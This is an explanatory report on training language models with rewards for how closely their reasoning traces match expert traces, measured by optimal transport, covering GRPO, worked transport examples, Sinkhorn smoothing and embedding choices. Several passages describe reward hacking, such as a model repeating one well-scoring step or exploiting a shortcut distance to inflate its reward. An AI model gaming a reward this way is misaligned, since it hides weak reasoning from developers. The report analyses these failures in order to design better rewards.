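# Rewarding language models for reasoning like an expert, measured by optimal transport

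## Why reward a model for reasoning like an expert?

Language models that tackle hard problems usually write out their working before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and a complete chain of thought, viewed as a series of steps, is a reasoning trace. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, some procedure gives the attempt a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, but it could also depend on the working. For example, developers could compare the model's steps with those an expert wrote for the same problem, and give a higher reward when the two are close. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one collection of points onto another as efficiently as possible, is one way to measure how close they are.

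A medical case shows what such a reward would do. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) collects 14,489 diagnostic cases from published case reports, with the clinicians' reasons. In one case, a patient with Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The clinicians ruled out a recurrence of Wilson disease because they found no abnormal copper. They ruled out the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus because its blood level had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the level fell. They found no other illness or drug use that could explain the symptoms, and diagnosed schizophrenia. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave only the first of these three reasons, the normal copper, and diagnosed "post-liver-transplant psychosis".

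A reward for closeness would be low here, because the model's copper step matches the clinicians' copper step but nothing in its attempt matches their other two steps. An attempt that also dealt with the drug and with other causes would score higher, so training would push the model towards attempts like that. A reward for the right diagnosis would also have been low in this case. But if the model had checked the copper, skipped everything else and happened to write "schizophrenia", it would have earned full marks for its answer and still scored low for closeness.

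Wu and colleagues argue that a medical diagnosis needs defensible reasons, because doctors have to obtain informed consent and work with colleagues, and because a patient whose doctor is right for the wrong reason may still get the wrong care. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4, now an old model, reached the correct diagnosis for incorrect reasons in up to a third of clinical scenarios.

### How a reward changes a model

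A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. The model is called a policy when viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. An output sampled from the policy during training is called a rollout.

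The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a reasoning attempt as a problem *x*, a series of intermediate steps *z*₁ to *z*ₜ, and an answer *y*. An outcome reward depends only on *x* and *y*, while a process reward depends on the steps. Training can use either or both.

The usual way of turning rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the policy produces a group of rollouts, 64 of them in the original experiments, and each rollout *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage is

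$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. A rollout that scored above the group's average has a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of every token in it. Below the average, the update lowers them. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and penalises drift away from an earlier copy of the model. Nothing in the formula measures quality in an absolute sense. A rollout's value depends entirely on its peers, which is why, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO often needs many samples per problem.

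### When every answer is right

Suppose a group has eight rollouts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then gives these advantages:

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none in the group |

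In the last row every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The advantages are also zero when every rollout in a group is wrong. As a model improves, more of its groups look like those at the bottom of the table. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that the advantages of correct rollouts shrink towards zero as accuracy rises.

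This is common. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on mathematics and found that 28–45% of groups had identical rewards for every rollout. Rollouts in these groups have zero advantage, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that they still count in the average used for the update, so if half the rollouts have zero advantage, the update is half the size it would otherwise be.

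Engineers can work around the wasted computation by discarding uniform groups and sampling new ones. Another method, from He and colleagues, adds made-up reward values to the group's statistics so that the real rollouts no longer sit exactly at the mean. They report accuracy gains of 4–6 percentage points. But every rollout in an all-correct group then gets the *same* positive advantage, so training reinforces a lucky proof as much as a careful one. Mixed groups have the same problem. In the third row of the table, all seven correct rollouts get +0.38, regardless of their reasoning. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) make this their central criticism of outcome rewards in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*. They also note that widely used mathematics datasets already include worked solutions, which ordinary GRPO training ignores.

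How much a model can gain from such a reward depends on how often its right answers come with bad reasoning, and the evidence on that is mixed. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 1,000 mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had each step judged separately. Of the 388 solutions with right answers, half contained at least one wrong step. On an easier set of mathematics problems, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, apparently because a mathematical answer is hard to guess. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, where guessing is right half the time, models often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique. Strong models may have less to gain. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not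 the Argument*, found reasoning errors in 24 of 154 correct physics solutions by three frontier models, but only 2 of the 154 lacked a valid argument for the answer.

These counts measure different things, because a model can make a wrong step, correct it later, and still give a sound argument. So the case for rewarding reasoning in mathematics is weaker than the figure of one half suggests, at least for the best models. The case is stronger in fields where a model can easily guess the right answer from a short list.

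Rewarding individual steps may help more when every attempt in a group is wrong. Xie and colleagues judged 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions to be correct, but an outcome reward gives these steps the same low score as the incorrect ones. A reward for the steps could identify the attempt that got furthest.

Some fields have no outcome reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as examples. Acceptable answers in these fields vary too widely for a program to check, but experts have left plenty of finished work. Comparison with an expert could therefore be the main source of reward there, instead of a way to break ties.

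### What to do with an expert's trace

The obvious thing to do with a good trace is to copy it. In supervised fine-tuning the developer shows the model a problem and an expert's solution, and adjusts the model to make that exact text more probable. The quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^e_t \mid x, y^e_{<t})$$

where *π* is the policy and *y*ᵉₜ is the expert's *t*-th token, given the problem *x* and all the expert's earlier tokens. The clinicians in the psychosis case wrote that the tacrolimus concentration "had not increased". A model that would rather write "drug levels were flat beforehand" gets no credit for meaning the same thing. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, add that a problem often has several valid solutions while the expert's trace contains just one, so that close copying can fit the model to surface wording and suppress reasoning it could already do.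 There is also a mismatch between training and use, which Cai and colleagues describe: during fine-tuning the model always continues from the expert's text, and afterwards it has to continue from its own, mistakes included.

Training a model to copy reasoning can make it worse, but it doesn't always. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about a thousand hard problems with traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. Its average score on four competition-level mathematics benchmarks fell from 24.6 to 16.6. But when Miao and colleagues used ten thousand problems, plain fine-tuning raised a different 7-billion-parameter model from 12.95 to 19.38 across six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues also improved diagnostic accuracy by fine-tuning on clinicians' reasons. Copying seems to hurt when the traces are long, difficult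 and few.

Another option is to train a judge, called a process reward model, which is a second model that scores each step of a trace. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, GRPO with step scores did better than GRPO with a single score at the end. But people have to label a great many steps as good or bad, and a judge trained once on a fixed collection of traces may become less reliable as the policy changes. Expert traces can replace the labels. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a judge on traces by people or by strong models. They warn that a judge trained only to tell expert text from model text will pick up on style. So they count the model's own traces as good examples when the answer agrees with the expert's, and they plant errors in expert traces to make bad ones.

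The remaining option, which this report covers, is to let the model write its own rollouts and score each by its closeness to the expert's trace. This needs only the trace and a measure of distance, with no step labels or trained judge. Deng and colleagues tested a related method. They split DeepSeek R1's solutions into steps, gave the model the earlier steps, let it reason privately, and rewarded the next step it wrote by how much of the text matched R1's. The average score was 27.6, against 24.5 for an outcome reward on the same problems. When they compared whole solutions instead, which is nearer to comparing complete traces, the score was 25.9. The gains are modest and the method used literal text matching, not optimal transport, so the result shows only that rewarding resemblance can help where training the model to copy the same solutions hurt.

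### Why the model can keep its own wording

Fine-tuning and rewarding closeness both pull the model towards an expert, but rewarding closeness should be gentler. *DeepSeekMath* describes fine-tuning and GRPO, a method that trains on rewards, in the same terms. Both take some text, work out which changes to the model would make that text more probable, and multiply those changes by a coefficient. In fine-tuning, the text is the expert's and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the text is the model's own and the coefficient depends on the reward, so the expert's text affects the update only through the reward.

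Suppose four rollouts all reach the right answer, with closeness scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. An outcome reward would score them equally, so the model would learn nothing from them. The closeness scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, which gives advantages of roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update therefore raises the probability of the words in the first rollout. It also makes two *correct* rollouts less likely, which is a good reason to be careful about how to combine closeness and correctness.

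How much freedom the model has in practice depends on the measure. Literal text matching penalises a synonym almost as heavily as a mistake. Deng and colleagues protected the model's style by leaving its private thinking out of the score. A transport cost computed from the meanings of the steps should penalise a change of wording much less.

### Closeness as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a developer rewards in place of the quality they want. Here, the developer wants sound reasoning but cannot measure it directly, so they measure how closely the model's reasoning resembles a case report by an expert who presumably reasoned soundly. The main question for this approach is when resemblance to an expert is a good proxy for good reasoning.

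Rewarding a model for reasoning like an expert can fail because good reasoning may differ greatly from the expert's. Zheng and colleagues score a rollout by whether it would change the model in the same direction as the expert solution would. On six problems with more than one method of solution, correct rollouts averaged 0.45 when they used the expert's method and 0.13 when they used another. Their measure is not a transport cost, but any reward for resemblance to a single trace has the same problem and could penalize a model for finding a better proof than the expert's.

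Bad reasoning can also be close to an expert's. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama model on clinicians' reasons, its new trace for the psychosis case reached the right diagnosis and covered all three of the clinicians' reasons. But the same trace dismissed organ rejection caused by missed medication because the patient's tacrolimus levels were low, which is what missed medication would cause. A check for the expert's reasons misses this mistake because it is in a step the expert never wrote.

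A model trained to raise the score may also learn to do so without reasoning any better, a problem known as reward hacking. Closeness to the expert's reasoning is probably most reliable as a proxy when sound reasoning mostly means considering the same things the expert did, such as ruling out rival diagnoses one by one. It seems least reliable when a problem has many unrelated solutions and the dataset contains only one of them.

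## How does optimal transport measure the gap between two reasoning traces?

Rewarding a model for reasoning like an expert requires a number for how far its trace is from the expert's. The two traces will rarely have the same number of steps and will almost never share a sentence, so there is no obvious way to pair their steps. Optimal transport treats each trace as a pile of material and measures the gap as the least work needed to turn one pile into the other.

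Optimal transport began in 1781, when the French mathematician Gaspard Monge studied how to move a heap of material into a new shape with the least effort. Monge's version sends everything at one spot to a single destination, which can make the task impossible, because one heap can't fill two holes unless it is divided. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed material from one spot to go to several places. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, explain that this also made the problem much easier to solve, because it became a linear program, which standard software handles well. Reasoning traces need Kantorovich's version because three steps in one trace can't be matched one-to-one with two in another.

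### The transport problem

The developer first turns each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. The developer also gives each step a weight, and each pair of a model step and an expert step a ground cost for moving weight between them. A common ground cost is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Optimal transport with this kind of ground cost is called semantic optimal transport.

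Suppose the model's trace has *n* steps with weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the expert's has *m* steps with weights *b*₁ to *b*ₘ, and each set of weights adds up to 1. Write *c*ᵢⱼ for the ground cost of matching model step *i* with expert step *j*. A transport plan is a table *P* in which the entry *P*ᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that goes from model step *i* to expert step *j*. The transport cost is the total price of the cheapest plan:

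$$T = \min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

The row constraint requires every model step to send out all of its weight, and the column constraint requires every expert step to receive exactly its full weight. Peyré and Cuturi compare this to a firm that ships raw material from warehouses to factories. Every warehouse must end up empty, every factory must get exactly what it needs, and the haulier charges a fixed price per unit on each route.

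### A worked example

Take the psychosis case and keep just two of the clinicians' reasons as the expert's steps: the normal copper (E1) and the tacrolimus level that had not risen (E2). Now imagine a model that writes three steps. M1 notes the normal copper, M2 notes the flat tacrolimus level, and M3 remarks that the symptoms began after the transplant. Each model step weighs 1/3 and each expert step weighs 1/2. These are the ground costs, invented for the example:

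| | E1 (copper) | E2 (tacrolimus) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (copper) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| M2 (tacrolimus) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| M3 (timing) | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If every model step could go to its nearest expert step, M1 would go to E1, and M2 and M3 would both go to E2. But E2 would then receive 2/3, and it only has room for 1/2. The extra 1/6 has to go to E1 instead. Moving it from M3 adds 0.1 per unit of weight (0.6 instead of 0.5), while moving it from M2 would add 0.5. So M3 should split its weight evenly:

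| | E1 | E2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| M2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| M3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Column total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The transport cost is

$$T = \tfrac13(0.1) + \tfrac13(0.2) + \tfrac16(0.6) + \tfrac16(0.5) \approx 0.283$$

M3 accounts for nearly two thirds of this, so the plan also shows where the model's trace departs from the expert's. Plans stay fairly readable for longer traces because at least one optimal plan always has at most *n* + *m* − 1 nonzero entries. With thirty model steps and twenty expert steps, that is at most 49 of the 600 cells.

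Longer traces need a solver, which can also prove that no plan has a lower cost. It finds a collection price for each model step and a delivery price for each expert step, such that the two prices for any pair add up to no more than the pair's ground cost. Here the collection prices are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the delivery prices are 0 and −0.1. Every plan must cost at least the weighted total of these prices, which is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 − 0.1/2 ≈ 0.283, exactly the cost of the plan above. Several plans can tie for the lowest cost. The transport cost is then still a single number, but each step's share of it can differ between plans, which complicates rewarding steps individually.

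### Why every expert step has to be covered

A simpler method would drop the constraint on the columns, match each model step to its nearest expert step, and average the costs. In the worked example, this makes little difference, giving 0.267 instead of 0.283.

But consider a model that writes M1 three times and stops. Each copy has a nearest match at 0.1, so the average is 0.10, and this trace would look much better than the one that dealt with both the copper and the drug. Under transport, half of the weight has to go to E2, because E2 must receive its full share:

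$$T = \tfrac12(0.1) + \tfrac12(0.8) = 0.45$$

Transport therefore ranks the two traces correctly, while nearest matching reverses their order. A model trained on nearest matches could raise its reward by finding one step that scores well and repeating it.

A developer could fix the repetitive trace's score by running nearest matching in both directions and keeping the higher cost, since matching each expert step to its nearest model step also gives 0.45. But a model could easily get around this by adding a single M2. A trace with nine copies of M1 and one M2 has a cost of only 0.11 in one direction and 0.15 in the other. Its transport cost is 0.39, because only a tenth of its weight is about tacrolimus, while E2 holds half of the expert trace's weight.

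So transport measures the proportions of a trace as well as its coverage. Nine copies of one sentence deserve a penalty. But a model might have good reason to spend nine *different* steps on copper and one on the drug, and with equal weights it would receive a similar penalty. The developer can reduce that penalty by changing the weights or loosening the constraints.

### From words to steps

Researchers used optimal transport to compare texts well before anyone trained reasoning models. *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Word Mover's Distance, which is the minimum cost of transporting one document's words to another's. The method removes very common words such as "the", weights each remaining word by its share of the document, and uses the straight-line distance between word embeddings as the ground cost.

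Their example compares "The President greets the press in Chicago" with two other sentences. "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" is at a distance of 1.07, and "The band gave a concert in Japan" is at 1.63. Neither shares a meaningful word with the original, so a method that counts shared words could not tell them apart. A shorter sentence, "Obama speaks in Illinois", is at 1.30. It has three meaningful words and the original has four, so some of the weight has to travel to a poorer match, just like M3's.

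Kusner and colleagues tested the distance by classifying documents according to their nearest neighbours, and it beat all seven competing methods on six of eight datasets. They also used nearest matching, in both directions, as a shortcut. Nearest matching drops a constraint, which can only lower the minimum, so the result is never above the true distance. A search program can therefore skip any document whose shortcut distance is too large, which avoided up to 95% of the full calculations on some datasets. The shortcut is safe in a search because the documents are fixed, but a model in training changes its output in response to the score, so it could learn to exploit the gap between the shortcut and the true distance.

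Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nested-Wasserstein Self-Imitation Learning for Sequence Generation*, turned a transport cost between words into a reward for writing sentences. In a single example chosen to illustrate the method, they compared two candidate sentences with a reference sentence. The first candidate mirrors the reference's structure, and the second is closer to it in meaning. BLEU, a standard score that counts shared words and phrases, gave the first 36.8 and the second 0. Comparing the average word embeddings of each sentence also favored the first, 84.1 to 42.5. The transport score narrowly favored the second, 80.1 to 76.3.

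Words are a poor unit for comparing reasoning traces. "Copper was normal and tacrolimus was high" and "copper was high and tacrolimus was normal" contain the same words, so the Word Mover's Distance between them is zero. An embedding of the whole step might tell them apart.

### When a transport cost is a Wasserstein distance

Many papers call any transport cost a Wasserstein distance, but the term has a narrower meaning. The ground cost has to be a true distance *d* raised to some power *p* of at least 1. A true distance is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical points, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The *p*-Wasserstein distance is then

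$$W_p = \left( \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, d_{ij}^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

with the same constraints on *P* as before. Peyré and Cuturi prove that *W*ₚ is itself a true distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality between whole traces.

One minus cosine similarity is not a true distance because it violates the triangle inequality. For three embeddings that point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cost is about 0.29 from 0 to 45 degrees and the same from 45 to 90, but the direct cost from 0 to 90 is 1, which is more than the other two combined. Zhang and colleagues use this ground cost and call the result a Wasserstein distance. In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) reserve that name for ground costs that meet the definition.

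The developer can get a true Wasserstein distance by first scaling every embedding to length one. One minus the cosine similarity then equals half the squared straight-line distance, so the transport cost *T* is half of *W*₂², and √(2*T*) is a Wasserstein distance. For the worked example it is about 0.75. Taking the square root never changes which of two rollouts is closer to the expert, so what the measure is called matters little for a reward. But the square root does change the size of the gaps between rollouts, which affects GRPO's advantages.

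### Why not use Kullback–Leibler divergence?

The usual way to compare two probability distributions in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the weights that the two distributions give to the same point *k*. If *p* gives weight to a point where *q* gives none, the divergence is infinite. When the points are embeddings of reasoning steps, this happens almost every time. "Drug levels were flat beforehand" and "the tacrolimus concentration had not increased" have slightly different embeddings, so the divergence between a trace with one and a trace with the other is infinite. It is also infinite between the clinicians' trace and a recipe for soup.

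Zhu and colleagues give the simplest case, in which one distribution has all its weight at a point *x* and the other has all its weight at a different point *y*. The KL divergence is infinite however close *x* and *y* are, but the 1-Wasserstein distance is the distance from *x* to *y*. A model whose early attempts have nothing in common with the expert's can therefore learn from the Wasserstein distance which attempt came nearest. The KL divergence works well in GRPO's penalty on drift, where both copies of the model give some probability to every token.

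This advantage depends on the ground cost. If the embeddings of "the level had risen" and "the level had not risen" lie close together, transport will match the two steps at almost no cost.

### The Sinkhorn algorithm

Exact solvers slow down quickly as the problem grows. With *n* points on each side, Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, put the number of operations at about *n*³ log *n*. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, showed that a small change to the problem makes it far faster to solve. The change adds a penalty to the cost:

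$$\min_{P} \; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

The constraints on the rows and columns stay the same. The penalty is zero when every model step spreads its weight across all the expert steps in proportion to their weights, and it grows as the matching becomes more selective. The number *ε* sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger *ε* gives a smoother plan.

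With this penalty, the best plan always has the form *P*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ*K*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *K*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*c*ᵢⱼ/*ε*). Only one multiplier for each row and one for each column remain unknown, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by trial and correction:

1. Compute the table *K* from the ground costs. Cheap pairs get large entries, and expensive pairs get entries near zero.
2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it add up to the weight of its model step.
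3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it add up to the weight of its expert step. This puts the rows slightly out again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both close enough.

Every *v*ⱼ starts at 1. Each round sets *u* to *a*/(*Kv*) and then *v* to *b*/(*K*ᵀ*u*), dividing entry by entry.

Take the worked example with *ε* = 0.1. After the rows have their first correction, the columns add up to 0.425 and 0.575 instead of 0.5 each. Correcting the columns leaves the rows at 0.392, 0.290 and 0.317, where each should be 0.333. Further rounds shrink the errors, and the table settles here:

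| | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| M2 | 0.006 | 0.328 |
| M3 | 0.161 | 0.172 |

This is very nearly the exact plan. A little of M2's weight has leaked to E1, and the cost is 0.286 instead of 0.283.

Each round takes about *n*² operations, and a graphics processor can work on many pairs of traces at once. On large problems, Cuturi found this method more than 100,000 times as fast as exact solvers on the same processor. A smaller *ε* gives a sharper plan but takes more rounds. If *ε* is very small, the program may also divide by zero. With *ε* = 0.001, for example, a ground cost of 0.8 becomes exp(−800), which an ordinary program rounds to zero. Programmers avoid this by working with logarithms.

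### The bias from smoothing

Smoothing raises the transport cost because the smoothed plan moves some weight between steps with high ground costs. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves that as *ε* grows without limit, the plan spreads each model step's weight across all the expert steps regardless of meaning, and the transport cost approaches the weighted average of all the ground costs. In the worked example, that average is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.5)/6 ≈ 0.483.

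The next table compares the three-step trace with the trace that only repeats M1. The costs are for the smoothed plans and exclude the penalty term.

| Smoothing *ε* | Three-step trace | M1 repeated |
|---|---|---|
| none (exact) | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.373 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.423 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| no limit | 0.483 | 0.450 |

Smoothing doesn't change the repetitive trace's score, because its steps are all the same and it doesn't matter how they are matched. By *ε* = 2, the repetitive trace ranks above the better one. A reward with that much smoothing would train the model to repeat itself, which the column constraint was meant to prevent.

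Zhu and colleagues advise choosing *ε* on the same scale as typical ground costs. The average ground cost in this example is about 0.5, and at *ε* = 0.5 the transport cost of the three-step trace is already almost a third too high. The advice is sound if "the same scale" means within a factor of ten or so, but a developer who took it literally and set *ε* to 0.5 would get a badly distorted reward.

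There is a correction for the bias. Under smoothing, even the cost of moving a trace onto itself is above zero, so the Sinkhorn divergence subtracts these self-costs. Write OT_ε for the smoothed minimum, including the penalty, α for the model's weighted steps and β for the expert's:

$$S_\varepsilon(\alpha, \beta) = \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha, \beta) - \tfrac12 \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha, \alpha) - \tfrac12 \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\beta, \beta)$$

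Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) explain in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* that minimising the smoothed cost alone pulls the points towards the middle of the target, so they cover a smaller area than they should. For reasoning, the middle of the target would be a vague step that is a fair match for everything.

Suppose the ground cost between E1 and E2 is 0.8, and a model writes only "Wilson disease and drug effects are both worth considering", at a ground cost of 0.3 from each. With very strong smoothing, a perfect copy of the expert's trace has a transport cost of 0.4, the average of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The vague step has a transport cost of only 0.3, so it ranks closer to the expert than the perfect copy does. The correction subtracts 0.2 from both scores for the expert's self-cost. It subtracts another 0.2 from the perfect copy for its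 own self-cost, but nothing more from the vague trace, which has no self-cost because it contains only one step. The perfect copy now scores 0 and the vague step 0.1, so the perfect copy correctly ranks closer to the expert.

Feydy and colleagues prove that, for suitable ground costs, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, whatever the value of *ε*. Their conditions cover squared straight-line distance over a bounded region, so they also cover the cosine cost when every embedding has length one. The correction adds little computation in GRPO because every rollout in a group is compared with the same expert trace. If the reward is minus the divergence, the expert's self-cost cancels out of the advantages, so the correction only requires computing the model's self-cost for each rollout.

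Many developers may not need smoothing, and the exact transport cost looks like the better default for traces divided into steps. Cuturi objected that exact solvers could take more than a few seconds per comparison on 2013 hardware once each side had a few hundred entries, but a trace of thirty steps is far below that size. Smoothing also makes the transport cost differentiable, which helps when a program adjusts a model by following the slope of that cost, but GRPO only needs the reward as a number.

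The Sinkhorn algorithm is more useful when the points are tokens, because there are many more of them. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare stretches of a model's internal activations between right and wrong rollouts, with 100 tokens per stretch in one experiment. The paper shows that the smoothed cost, including its penalty, is never below the exact cost and exceeds it by at most *ε* log *n*. With *n* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, the difference is less than 0.05.

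## What has to be chosen before two traces can be compared?

A developer who compares real traces has to choose the steps, ground costs and weights that were given in the worked example. Each choice can change which of two rollouts is closer to the expert's trace. Plain transport also ignores the order of the steps and requires a match for every step, and the developer may not want either property.

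### Where one step ends

Researchers define a step in very different ways. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) starts a new step only where the model writes "Alternatively", so a single step can hold a whole attempt at the problem. *The Shape of Reasoning* (Tan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cuts traces at every line break and then into smaller pieces. *SALA* (2026), a method for choosing which solved examples to show a model, uses a more abstract unit. A language model turns each problem and candidate example into a series of operations from a fixed list, which removes almost all the wording and any detail the list doesn't cover.

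The choice of unit can change which of two traces is closer to the expert's. Suppose a rollout has one sentence about copper in its first paragraph and three about tacrolimus in its second, and each sentence and paragraph has the ground costs of M1 or M2 in the worked example. If the units are paragraphs, each topic has half the weight and the transport cost is 0.15. If the units are sentences, copper has only a quarter of the weight, so some of the tacrolimus weight has to go to the expert's copper step and the transport cost is 0.30. The original three-step trace has one sentence per paragraph and a transport cost of 0.283 either way, so the new rollout is closer to the expert's trace than the original only if the developer counts paragraphs.

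Tokens are the smallest unit to compare. *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) represents each token by its position and its hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally when it reaches that token. Hidden states depend on context, so "high" after "copper" differs from "high" after "tacrolimus", a difference the Word Mover's Distance can't capture. But the developer has to run the expert's text through the model as well. If that model is the one being trained, each update changes its hidden states and therefore the measure of closeness, unless the developer keeps a frozen copy for the comparison.

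### The embedding model

*SemCoT* (2025), a method for shortening chains of thought, warns against taking the embeddings from the language model itself, because training shapes them for predicting the next token and the distances between them may not reflect what sentences mean. It adds a separate sentence encoder on top.

A related problem is that embeddings from pre-trained language models tend to give even random pairs of words a fairly high cosine similarity. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment* (Arase, Bao and Yokoi, 2023) addresses this by subtracting the average embedding of the whole collection of texts from every embedding. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the average is (10, 0), and an expert's single step is at (10, 1). One rollout's step is at (20, 2) and another's is at (10, 3). The first points in the same direction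 as the expert's, so its ground cost is 0, while the second's is about 0.02. After the subtraction, the expert's step is at (0, 1) and the rollouts' steps are at (10, 2) and (0, 3), so the first rollout's ground cost rises to 0.80 and the second's falls to 0.

Ground costs from real traces are also less tidy than those in the worked example. Tan and colleagues matched traces from eight open models with human solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The matched steps had an average cosine similarity of about 0.43, which is a ground cost of about 0.57. Tan and colleagues caution that their results can change with the embedding model, the way the text is split or the distance measure, even when the logic of the text stays the same.

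If the embeddings leave out a detail, no later choice can restore it. In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm by comparing video frames of its attempts with frames from an expert's demonstration. In one task, where the arm had to put a brown block into a hole, it learned to copy the expert's movement but left the block behind, apparently because the block was nearly the same colour as the table and the image encoder did not capture it.

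### The ground cost

The two usual ground costs are one minus the cosine similarity and the straight-line distance. They can disagree even about single words. Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues (2020), in *Word Rotator's Distance*, measured how far "noodle" is from "pho", a Vietnamese noodle dish, and from "snack":

| | "pho" | "snack" |
|---|---|---|
| One minus cosine similarity | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Straight-line distance | 3.52 | 3.39 |

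So "pho" is closer by angle and "snack" is closer in a straight line. For two embeddings of lengths *r* and *s* with an angle *θ* between them, the squared straight-line distance is

$$2rs(1 - \cos\theta) + (r - s)^2$$

The last term is large whenever one embedding is much longer than the other, even if they point the same way. Yokoi and colleagues argue that length mostly reflects how important a word is, and direction reflects what it means. On a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the cosine correlated with the ratings at 0.78 and the straight-line distance at 0.62.

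When every embedding is scaled to length one, straight-line distance and cosine cost rank single pairs of steps the same way, but they can still rank whole traces differently. Suppose trace A copies one of the expert's two steps exactly, and its other step is a distance of 1 from its match. Both steps of trace B are a distance of 0.6 from their matches. The average distance is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so A is closer. The cosine cost is half the squared distance, so its average is 0.25 for A and 0.18 for B, which makes B closer. The cosine cost penalises one large departure more heavily than several small ones. This is probably better for reasoning, where rewording every step is harmless but replacing one step may not be.

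Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues (2024) warn in *Align Your Intents* that an earlier transport method for training control systems could give drastically different results depending on which of these costs it used.

### The weights

Giving every step equal weight is simple, but it counts "Let me look at this again" as much as the step that settles the diagnosis. A developer could instead weight each step by its length or by an importance rating from people or another model.

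A rollout with two slightly vague steps, one at a ground cost of 0.2 from E1 and the other at 0.3 from E2, would have a transport cost of 0.25, lower than the three-step trace's 0.283. The three-step trace does worse only because of M3, the remark about timing. If the developer gives M1 and M2 weights of 0.45 each and M3 a weight of 0.1, the three-step trace's cost falls to 0.19, which makes it the closer of the two.

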